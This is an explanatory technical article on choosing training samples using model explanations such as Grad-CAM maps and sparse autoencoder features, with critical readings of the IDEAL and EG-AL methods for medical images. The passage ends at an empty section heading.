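# Explanation-guided selection of training data

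## What it means to select training samples by explanation

In machine learning, explanation-guided data selection means choosing training samples by looking at how a model processes each one. A sample is a single training example, such as an X-ray with its diagnosis or an instruction with a good answer. Most selection methods use only the model's output, measuring how wrong or uncertain it is. Explanation-guided methods instead use interpretability tools, which researchers developed to inspect trained networks, and reduce the result to one number per sample, the explanation score. Published attempts range from work on chest X-rays in 2021 to work on large language models in 2025 and 2026. The practical test for all of them is whether the chosen samples train a better model than a random subset of the same size.

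### Choosing from a pool

Data selection starts with a candidate pool (all available samples) and a budget (the number to keep). People do it to save on labelling or computing, and sometimes because part of the pool is bad enough to do harm. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) splits every such method into a utility function, which maps each sample to a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses those numbers to decide which samples to keep.

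The ideal procedure would train a model on every possible subset and keep the subset that produced the best model. This is impractical because a pool of 100 samples has about 75 million subsets of size 5 alone, and each would need its own training run. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) describes the usual shortcut, which is to score every sample separately and take the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. The shortcut assumes that adding a sample never makes the trained model worse, and that each further sample helps a little less than the one before. Real pools often violate the first assumption, since a mislabelled sample can easily make a model worse.

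### Why hard samples are a problem

The usual scores are loss and uncertainty. Loss measures how wrong the model is on a labelled sample. For a classifier it is normally $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability for the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Uncertainty is often measured by entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is higher when the predicted probabilities are spread more evenly across the classes. With two classes, entropy peaks at 0.69 for an even split and falls to 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10. A confidently wrong prediction therefore has high loss and low entropy. Entropy can be computed without a label, so it is the natural choice for active learning, where the current model helps choose which unlabelled samples a person labels in each round.

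A sample that scores high on either measure is "hard" for the model, and there is a decent theoretical case for training on such samples. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) analysed a simplified classification problem in which the number of samples $P$ far exceeds the number of input dimensions $N$. The best strategy there is to keep only the $2N$ hardest examples. Test error then shrinks in proportion to $N/P$, compared with $\sqrt{N/P}$ for ordinary training with common losses, so a hundred times more data cuts the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

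A sample can be hard because it holds something the model has yet to learn, or because its label is wrong. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, trained on only the tenth of each large batch with the highest losses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for uniform sampling. When they switched 10% of the labels at random, uniform sampling reached 85%, but selection by loss fell to 28%, because the corrupted samples had the highest losses and were therefore selected repeatedly. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Loss Values*, found that the losses of correctly labelled hard samples and mislabelled samples were nearly indistinguishable in size at the start of training.

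Both groups also propose remedies that don't use explanations. Mindermann and colleagues subtract from each sample's loss the loss that a second model, trained on separate data, has on the same sample. Neither model can predict a wrong label well, so the difference stays small and the sample ranks low. With 10% noise on CIFAR-10, this rule reached 91%. Qin and colleagues track each sample's loss over several passes through the data and check whether it falls along with the average loss on a small clean set. An explanation score has to be compared with methods like these as well as with raw loss.

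Explanation scores rest on the assumption that the evidence a model used can separate two kinds of hard sample. *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification* (Dangeti, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes informative uncertainty, where the model responds to a meaningful part of a heart recording that it has not yet learned to classify, from unreliable uncertainty, where its response is scattered.

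### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of arithmetic, and the values its internal units compute are called activations. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs.

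A saliency map marks how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes one by taking the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Most of the medical work uses a coarser method called Grad-CAM, from the 2016 paper *Grad-CAM* by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues.

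1. Run the image through the network. Record the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the raw score $y^c$ of the class $c$ in question, before the network converts scores to probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every activation in those maps.
3. Average the gradients over each map's $Z$ positions, which gives one importance weight per map: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
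4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps. One is active only in the top left corner, with a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5. The other is active only in the bottom right, with a value of 2 and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right. The last step keeps the top left and removes the bottom right because it counted against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a 14 by 14 grid of values, which software then stretches over the image as a heatmap.

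Such a heatmap looks convincing whether or not it is right. The standard check, called deletion, blanks out parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) ran this check on a breast MRI classifier and summarised each run by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Removing patches from the model's computation gave 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for a random order. Painting the patches black instead gave 0.347 and 0.355. Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order therefore depends heavily on how the patches are blanked out.

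Scores that compare a map with a region drawn by an expert are also limited because the region shows where the disease is, and the model may get the right answer from somewhere else. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations are only a proxy, since a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the surroundings will look wrong. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), the baseline classifier of brain tumours got about 95% of pituitary tumours right, yet the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from cues outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows. We therefore cannot tell from a low overlap score alone whether the model has found a shortcut,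 the map is poor, or the model used helpful context that the expert did not outline.

### Sparse autoencoders

Work on language models mostly starts from the model's activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of a few thousand activations for every token. Individual entries in the vector, called units, are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes one unit that is active for both academic citations and web requests. Two unrelated texts can therefore look similar if they activate the same units.

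A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that rewrites the vector in a form where each entry is easier to name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the design they used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Training starts with a large stock of activation vectors $x$ from the language model, which itself stays unchanged. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, turns each $x$ into a much longer vector of features:

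$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the features. Every feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ in activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

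The squared term is the reconstruction loss, which alone would allow the SAE to spread every input over thousands of features. The second term penalizes each active feature, so the SAE has to rebuild $x$ from as few as it can, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without becoming any sparser. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest features for each token, setting the rest to zero. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most. Data selection needs only the encoder and some way of combining the features of single tokens into one description of the whole sample, such as an average.

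Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and around 65% were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. All of the team's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's raw activations. They attribute this to the SAE's reconstruction holding less information than the original activations. They think SAEs are better at discovering unexpected concepts than at detecting concepts someone has already named. Data selection falls somewhere between these two uses. Anyone proposing a selection method built on SAE features should at least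 show that it beats the same method run on raw activations.

### From an explanation to a decision

The methods differ widely in detail but follow the same basic steps. They run a model on every sample in the pool, compute an explanation of how the model processed each one, such as a Grad-CAM map or a vector of SAE features, and reduce that explanation to a single number. They then rank the samples by this number and keep a share of them, though some methods use a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. Some methods select samples once before training, and others repeat the selection in every round.

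Most of the judgement lies in choosing how to reduce each explanation to one number. A 14 by 14 map has 196 values and an SAE vector may have more than a hundred thousand, and the reduction discards nearly all of that information. If the score measures how concentrated the map is, an X-ray whose map is concentrated on a diseased lung gets the same score as one whose map is equally concentrated on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

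Designers also disagree about whether to keep the samples a model processes well or those it processes badly. Dangeti and colleagues keep samples that the model processes well by their measure. Among the recordings it is unsure of, they keep those with a concentrated map, which they take as a sign of a real signal, and discard those with a scattered one. Other designers prefer samples the model processes badly, such as scans where the map misses the region an expert marked, because these have the most to correct. The first rule discards a sample with a scattered map, while the second prioritizes it. Either rule can be right in its own setting, because a map may be scattered when the input is noise or when the model has not yet learned where the signal is. Samples selected for high loss have the same ambiguity, and a designer who picks either rule is making an assumption about which cause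 is more common in the pool.

Other methods instead prefer samples that add something new. The greedy method in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) accepts a sample if it activates SAE features that no sample chosen so far has activated. No fixed ranking can express this preference, because a sample's value changes every time the set grows. Albalak and colleagues call the general aim diversification and contrast it with distribution matching, which picks samples that resemble a target. Ma and colleagues use distribution matching and measure resemblance with SAE features.

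### Two neighbours: explanation losses and influence

Explanations can also enter the training loss. Nobody picks samples in that case. The model trains on all of them, and an extra term pushes its explanations in some direction, so that the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Akter and colleagues studied a loss term that penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map of a flipped scan and the flipped map of the original. It raised the share of brain scans whose brightest map point lay inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. The score on the deletion test, which removes the image piece by piece, got slightly worse, going from 0.36 to 0.41, while the score on the reverse test, which restores the image piece by piece, got slightly better. The maps had moved toward the tumours, but there was no consistent evidence that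 the model relied on the tumours more. Selection methods act on explanations less directly, and improvements in their maps should be treated with the same caution.

Influence methods do select samples, but they estimate an effect instead of describing a process. The question they answer is how much training on a candidate $p$ would lower the loss on a target example $q$. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, set out the core calculation. Write $G_p$ and $G_q$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's parameters. One small training step on $p$ moves the parameters by $-\eta G_p$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and so the loss on $q$ changes by approximately

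$$-\eta\, G_q \cdot G_p$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $p$ should help with $q$. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but it takes the gradient of a class score with respect to activations. That gradient describes the model's current prediction and doesn't estimate how training on the sample would change the model.

Influence methods therefore have the stronger theoretical case, because they try to estimate the quantity that matters for selection. But the estimate covers only a single small step, and Ma and colleagues point out that a lower loss on the target examples does not always mean a better model after instruction tuning. The differences from random selection are also modest. Zhang and colleagues compared their gradient-based selection with random selection across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, and found an average absolute difference of 2.6 points.

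### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

Papers on several of the methods report gains in macro-F1, which can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the selection. A confusion matrix, which counts predictions by true class, shows this. In this invented example, a test set holds 900 normal heart recordings and 100 diseased ones. Two classifiers are tested on it, one trained on the full pool and the other on the pool with many of the normal recordings removed.

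| True class | Full pool: called normal | Full pool: called diseased | Fewer normals: called normal | Fewer normals: called diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (900) | 890 | 10 | 840 | 60 |
| Diseased (100) | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The full-pool classifier gets 920 of 1,000 right, or 92%, but calling every recording normal would score 90%. Precision and recall each measure performance on one class at a time. Precision is the share of recordings assigned to a class that actually belong to it. The classifier called 40 recordings diseased and was right about 30, so its precision for disease is 0.75. Recall is the share of recordings in a class that the classifier found, here 30 of 100, or 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either one is low. It is 0.43 for disease and 0.96 for the normal class.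 Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, however rare each class is, and comes to 0.69.

The classifier trained on fewer normal samples gets 910 right, so accuracy drops to 91%. For disease, precision falls to 0.54, but recall rises to 0.70 and brings F1 up to 0.61. F1 for the normal class stays almost the same, at 0.95, so macro-F1 rises to 0.78.

A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Removing normal recordings from training makes disease appear more common, so the classifier labels more borderline cases as diseased. More patients get a correct diagnosis, but more healthy people get a false alarm. Since there are only 100 diseased recordings, the 40 extra correct diagnoses count heavily in macro-F1, but accuracy falls because the 50 extra false alarms outnumber them. Real classifiers show similar trade-offs. The breast MRI model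 of Poolpol and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.57 and a macro-F1 of 0.52. It was right 77% of the time when it labeled a case malignant, and it found 53% of the malignant cases.

Any rule that discards mostly normal recordings could produce the gain in the table, even if its score held no information about which individual recordings are worth keeping. Other selection scores can also change the class mix. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of the CIFAR-100 photographs in which a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the data, and selection by loss took more samples from the rare classes than uniform sampling did. A plain random subset keeps the pool's class mix, so comparing against it cannot show whether a gain comes from the changed mix. When macro-F1 is the measure, the comparison also needs a random subset with the same number of samples from each class as the selected one.

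## Ranking chest X-rays for labelling by their saliency maps (IDEAL, 2021)

IDEAL, short for interpretability-driven sample selection, is an early method for using explanations to choose training samples. Mahapatra presented it in *Interpretability-Driven Sample Selection Using Self Supervised Learning For Disease Classification And Segmentation* (2021) as the first use of saliency maps to guide active learning. Mahapatra, Poellinger and colleagues published a journal version the same year. The method is meant for hospitals that have plenty of X-rays but few radiologists with time to label them.

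IDEAL starts with a model trained on a small labelled share of the data, 10% in the experiments, and then works in rounds. In each round, a scoring rule turns the current model's saliency map for each unlabelled image into one number. A radiologist labels the 16 images with the highest scores, the model trains further with them, and the updated model produces new maps for the next round.

The idea came from comparing saliency maps with maps of the model's uncertainty. Mahapatra noticed that the distribution of brightness values in saliency maps differed visibly between informative and uninformative X-rays. The maps also became sharper as training went on. Both observations come from a few example images.

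### From a map to a score

The simplest of the three scores is kurtosis, which measures how far the spread of a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. For a map with $n$ pixel values $s_i$ and mean $\bar{s}$, it is

$$k = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2\right)^2}$$

Two ten-pixel saliency maps can have the same total brightness but different kurtosis. If one pixel has the value 10 and the other nine are 0, the mean is 1, the variance is (81 + 9)/10 = 9, and the average fourth power of the deviations is (6,561 + 9)/10 = 657. The kurtosis is therefore 657/81, or about 8.1. If five pixels have the value 2 and the other five are 0, every pixel is 1 away from the mean, so the kurtosis is 1. IDEAL would send the image with the first map to the radiologist.

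The formula does not depend on where the bright pixels are, and it is very sensitive to outliers. In an otherwise empty map of 320 by 320 pixels, an evenly bright patch covering 5% of the area gives a kurtosis of 18, while a single bright pixel gives more than 100,000.

The second score uses radiomics, a set of standard measurements computed from medical images. Mahapatra applied three groups of them to the saliency maps, covering brightness, texture and shape. Within each group, an exhaustive search picked the combination that best predicted the disease label. For brightness, it kept kurtosis, skewness, entropy and total energy. The search needs disease labels, which active learning is supposed to save. A Borda count then ranks the images on each measurement and adds up the ranks, and the image with the lowest total goes first. An image ranked 2nd, 5th, 1st and 3rd (total 11) goes ahead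 of one ranked 1st three times and 20th once (total 23).

The third score, "deep features", is an attempt to learn what a useful map looks like. It relies on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

1. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduces each saliency map to 32 numbers.
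2. A clustering algorithm sorts the maps into ten groups according to these numbers.
3. A radiologist labels the most typical image in each group.
4. The classifier trains with that image added, and the change in its AUC on a validation set determines the rank of the whole group.
5. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to predict a map's group rank from its 32 numbers. Its predictions then rank new images.

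Step 4 is fragile because a whole group's rank depends on the effect of one image. The validation set had only about 104 images, and one extra training image probably changes the AUC by less than the random variation between training runs.

It is also unclear how many labels the ranking model needs. Mahapatra describes the number as minimal, with one label for each of the ten groups. But the published training procedure repeats the clustering and labelling until it has used every training image. If the experiments followed that procedure, the ranking model had already learned from all the labels before it selected any images.

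### The experiment

Mahapatra tested IDEAL on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The test used 1,036 images of patients with effusion from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist checked the images and their labels. About 725 images (70%) were used for training, 104 (10%) for validation and 207 (20%) for testing. Calculating an AUC also requires images without effusion, which the paper does not describe, so the actual sets may have been larger.

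The classifier was DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network. The saliency maps came from Deep Taylor, a method that works backwards from the prediction through the network's layers. Mahapatra compared IDEAL with random selection and with an uncertainty score, which measures how much the predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off. The AUC figures are averages over ten runs.

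| Selection method | Training data needed to match full-data training | Final AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep features | 33% | 0.978 |
| Radiomics, brightness | 37% | 0.954 |
| Kurtosis | 44% | 0.934 |
| Radiomics, texture | not reported | 0.919 |
| Uncertainty | 53% | 0.910 |
| Full-data training | 100% | 0.864 |
| Radiomics, shape | not reported | 0.701 |
| Random | did not surpass it | not reported |

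With 725 training images, selection by deep features needed about 240 labels to match full-data training, while selection by uncertainty needed about 385. In paired t-tests, deep features had a significantly higher final AUC than every other method with a reported figure.

Unlike macro-F1, AUC does not depend on a decision threshold, so a method cannot raise it simply by making the classifier call more borderline cases diseased. For the same reason, AUC shows little about precision and recall at the threshold used in practice. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The model ranked images for edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC of 0.83, but its recall for edema was 0.8% at the threshold they had tuned on ChestX-ray14.

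### What could explain the final gap

Deep features reached a final AUC 11 points above full-data training, but selection can hardly explain the gap. Deep features did best with 95% of the training data, which left out only about 36 of the 725 images. The shape score ended 28 points below deep features, although both methods had by then selected nearly the same images.

One possible cause is the order of training. Full-data training uses all the images from the start, whereas IDEAL adds them in batches and keeps updating the same model. Mahapatra similarly suggests that samples can have more influence early in training than later. If this is right, the final gap comes from the training schedule, and a hospital that already had all its labels could get the same benefit by training on the images in a good order.

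The extra updates from adding 16 images at a time, over around 40 rounds, might also help, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the random runs had a different schedule. Random selection also adds images in rounds, and it never beat full-data training.

The test set has only 207 images, half of them showing effusion, so an AUC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.026. That is too small to explain an 11-point difference, but it could account for some of the differences between the selection methods. Averaging over ten runs does not remove this error if every run used the same test images.

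The full-data figure may also be the wrong comparison. Mahapatra gives it as 0.8686 in one place and 0.8638 in another. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reports exactly 0.8638 for effusion, also with DenseNet-121. That network was trained on 70% of ChestX-ray14, about 78,000 images, and tested on a random fifth of the collection. The match could be a coincidence, and the t-test against full-data training implies that Mahapatra had separate runs to compare. But if the number did come from *CheXNet*, the IDEAL and full-data AUCs were measured on different test images with labels of different quality. Software extracted the original ChestX-ray14 labels from radiology reports, while a radiologist had checked the images for IDEAL. Cleaner labels can raise an AUC considerably. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 averaged 0.829 over ten findings on the NIH images and 0.893 on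 Vietnamese images labelled by five radiologists, and they think cleaner labels contributed to the difference.

The results at 33% are more informative because the methods had chosen different images by that point. Comparing the methods at the same share of data also avoids relying on the doubtful full-data figure. A cleaner test would train one network from scratch on the third of the images that IDEAL chose and another on a random third, then compare them, but Mahapatra doesn't report one.

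### The ablations

Several further experiments support the claim that the ranking is informative. In one, Mahapatra reversed it and chose the lowest-scoring images first. The AUC rose very slowly until about 60% of the data was in the training set, then faster as the images that IDEAL had scored highly were added. This shows that the order matters, but not whether the benefit comes from choosing better images or from a better schedule for adding them.

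The most useful control applied the same scores to the original X-rays instead of their saliency maps. Every score did worse on the X-rays, so the maps contributed something beyond the images' brightness, texture and shape.

Mahapatra also replaced Deep Taylor with Grad-CAM. The selection methods ranked in a similar order and still beat the uncertainty score, but each had a lower AUC than with Deep Taylor. Mahapatra attributes this to Grad-CAM highlighting areas outside the lungs in uninformative images. If the model was using those areas, however, highlighting them was not a fault in the map.

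The pattern was similar on 1,132 images with pneumonia and on a task of outlining glands in 165 images of bowel tissue. *Graph Node Based Interpretability Guided Sample Selection for Active Learning* (Mahapatra, Poellinger and Reyes, 2023) describes a later version for X-rays with several disease labels. This version links images in a graph by the similarity of their saliency maps.

In a reader test, a radiologist diagnosed 50 images that IDEAL rated as informative and 50 that it rated as uninformative, without knowing which were which. He took longer on the informative images (4.0 seconds against 3.4) and got 41 of them right, compared with 36 of the uninformative ones. With one reader and 50 images in each group, chance would produce a difference in accuracy this large about a quarter of the time.

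### Whether the maps depend on the model

IDEAL assumes that a saliency map reflects what the current model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this. One replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. In both tests, the maps should change a lot if they reflect what the model has learned.

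Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a model.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the random-weights test to Deep Taylor with iNNvestigate, the software library that IDEAL also used. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two other convolutional networks. Deep Taylor's maps barely changed when the later layers had random weights, or when the method explained a random class instead of the correct one.

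The cause lies in how Deep Taylor works. It starts from the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it to the units below in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices turns different starting vectors toward the same direction.

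A small example shows how fast this happens. Multiplying the perpendicular starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.80. The similarity rises to 0.98 after a second multiplication and 0.997 after a third. The software rescales every finished map, so only the direction matters, and the starting vector has almost no effect even though it holds the information from the last layers, which determine the prediction.

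The mathematical theory behind the method gives little reason to trust it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives the method from a separate Taylor expansion at each layer, which approximates a function near a chosen reference point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, showed that if the reference points may vary with the input, the theory can justify virtually any explanation. If they are constant, the method reduces to multiplying the gradient by the input.

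Methods in this family still have the problem. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a related method called SplitLRP produced almost identical maps after the last three layers of VGG-16 were given random weights (rank correlation about 1.00). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backpropagation rules among the design choices that commonly lead to failed sanity checks.

A map that fails the random-weights test can still be useful. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that such maps show the input information a model uses, and point out that they do well when researchers hide the highlighted pixels and measure how the prediction changes. They also review an objection to the test. Random weights in the top layers tend to preserve the scale of the activations below, so large activations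 keep contributing strongly and there may be good reason for a map to stay similar. Sixt and colleagues add that low-level features may be enough for some diseases, and effusion could be one of them.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that for a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, methods like Deep Taylor approximately return the input image. This makes IDEAL's control with the original X-rays more valuable. Scoring the maps worked better than scoring the X-rays, which should not have happened if the maps contained only the image. The maps probably did reflect something the network had learned, perhaps mostly in its early layers. Running IDEAL on maps from an untrained DenseNet-121 would test this directly, but Mahapatra did not include that control.

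The Grad-CAM results are harder to interpret, because Grad-CAM depends more clearly on the model than Deep Taylor does, yet it gave worse selections. Low resolution may be part of the reason, since a Grad-CAM map from DenseNet-121 has only 10 by 10 values for a 320-pixel X-ray, which leaves little texture or shape to measure.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) provides independent evidence that Grad-CAM maps of chest X-ray classifiers contain real information. The brightest point of a DenseNet-121 map fell inside the region a radiologist had marked in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more often than in a shuffled control. Restoring an image piece by piece in the order given by the map also recovered the prediction slightly faster than restoring it in random order, with areas under the curve of 0.690 and 0.666 respectively. Attention heatmaps from general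 medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, did much worse. In most of these models, the heatmaps were negatively correlated with how much hiding each part of the image changed the answer.

A map that depends on the model may still be of little use once it is reduced to a single score. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed that Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test on their DenseNet-121, then measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. They used the same network and NIH dataset as IDEAL, but to detect wrong predictions rather than to choose images to label. On the NIH data, 63.6% of the findings that the model reported as present were false alarms, and keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps raised this to 64.8%. Adding concentration to a detector that already used the model's confidence improved its AUC by no more than about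 0.01 at any of the three sites. They explain that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence in the chest, so its map looks much like that of a correct finding.

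## Selecting scans where the model looks in the wrong place (EG-AL, 2026)

EG-AL (explainability-guided active learning) compares each saliency map with a region that a radiologist has marked, to check whether the bright area lies on the disease. IDEAL scored saliency maps without this check. Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, designed EG-AL to find scans that the model classifies confidently but for the wrong reasons. These scans have low entropy, so selection by uncertainty misses them. *Similarity-as-Evidence* (2026), a paper on a different active-learning method for medical images, shows a few examples of the problem, in which the Grad-CAM maps of an overconfident rival model often highlighted the edge of the skull instead of the brain tumour.

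### The score

The first half of the score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $H(x)$. The second is the Dice distance, which measures how badly two areas overlap, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Let $M_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $R_i$ be 1 inside the expert's region and 0 outside it. Then

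$$D(x) = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i M_i R_i}{\sum_i M_i + \sum_i R_i}$$

$$\text{Score}(x) = \lambda H(x) + (1-\lambda) D(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between entropy and the map. At $\lambda = 1$ the rule is ordinary selection by entropy, and at $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the map.

Suppose the expert's region covers 10 pixels and the map's values add up to 30, with only 2 of that inside the region. The Dice distance is then 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. The table compares this scan with two invented scans whose maps fit better, using natural logarithms and $\lambda = 0.5$.

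| Scan | Predicted probabilities | Entropy | Dice distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, map misplaced | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Fairly sure, map well placed | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Undecided, map well placed | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Entropy alone would rank the confident scan last. EG-AL ranks it above the fairly sure scan but still below the undecided one. A scan with a completely certain prediction can score at most 0.5, even if its map misses the region entirely, so EG-AL will rarely select one while the pool still holds many undecided scans.

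The published examples suggest that this happened in practice. Uddin and colleagues show four selected scans, all with scores above 1, and present one that scored 1.019 as a confident prediction with a misplaced map. The map can contribute at most 0.5 to that score, so the rest must come from entropy. With three classes and entropy measured in bits, the model gave its preferred class a probability of at most about 76%. With natural logarithms, the limit would be about 50%.

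The Dice distance also depends on the size of the lesion. On a Grad-CAM grid of 10 by 10 cells, each cell covers 1% of the scan. If a tumour covers a quarter of one cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, the model is looking in the right place, but the Dice distance is still 0.6. EG-AL therefore favours scans with small lesions. These may well be useful training samples, but a rule that picked the scans with the smallest lesions would find them without a saliency map. Uddin and colleagues don't test such a rule.

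A healthy scan has no region, so its Dice distance is 1 wherever the model looks. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments because every class is a type of abnormality, but in an ordinary hospital pool the rule would give every healthy scan the maximum misalignment score.

### The experiment

Uddin and colleagues used three public datasets. BraTS contains brain MRI scans with outlined tumours. VinDr-CXR and SIIM-COVID contain chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. Training started with 150 random images, balanced across the classes. In each of seven rounds, EG-AL scored the remaining images and added the 60 with the highest scores, which brought the training set to 570 images. The comparison added 60 random images per round.

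The classifier was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained further as a prototypical network. This kind of network turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors of a few labelled images from each class, here five, into a "prototype" for that class. It classifies other images by their distance from the prototypes. Each training step draws equally from all classes, so a change in the class mix of the selected images should matter less than in ordinary training.

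The table gives averages over five random seeds, in percent, with standard deviations for accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy at start | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, EG-AL | AUC, random | AUC, EG-AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | 45.1 | 58.0 ± 3.5 | 77.2 ± 1.4 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| VinDr-CXR | 34.6 | 45.5 ± 3.5 | 52.4 ± 2.4 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SIIM-COVID | 30.3 | 38.3 ± 3.8 | 52.7 ± 2.7 | 54.2 | 66.9 |

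EG-AL beat random selection on all three datasets, by 19, 7 and 14 points of accuracy, and the differences are too large to be noise between seeds. But the random runs were remarkably poor. On SIIM-COVID, adding 420 labelled images lowered the AUC slightly, from 56.7 to 54.2. On BraTS, accuracy under random selection levelled off near 60% and fell in some of the later rounds. These models gained so little from nearly four times as much data that there may be a problem with their training, and a better training schedule might narrow EG-AL's lead.

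### How much entropy achieves alone

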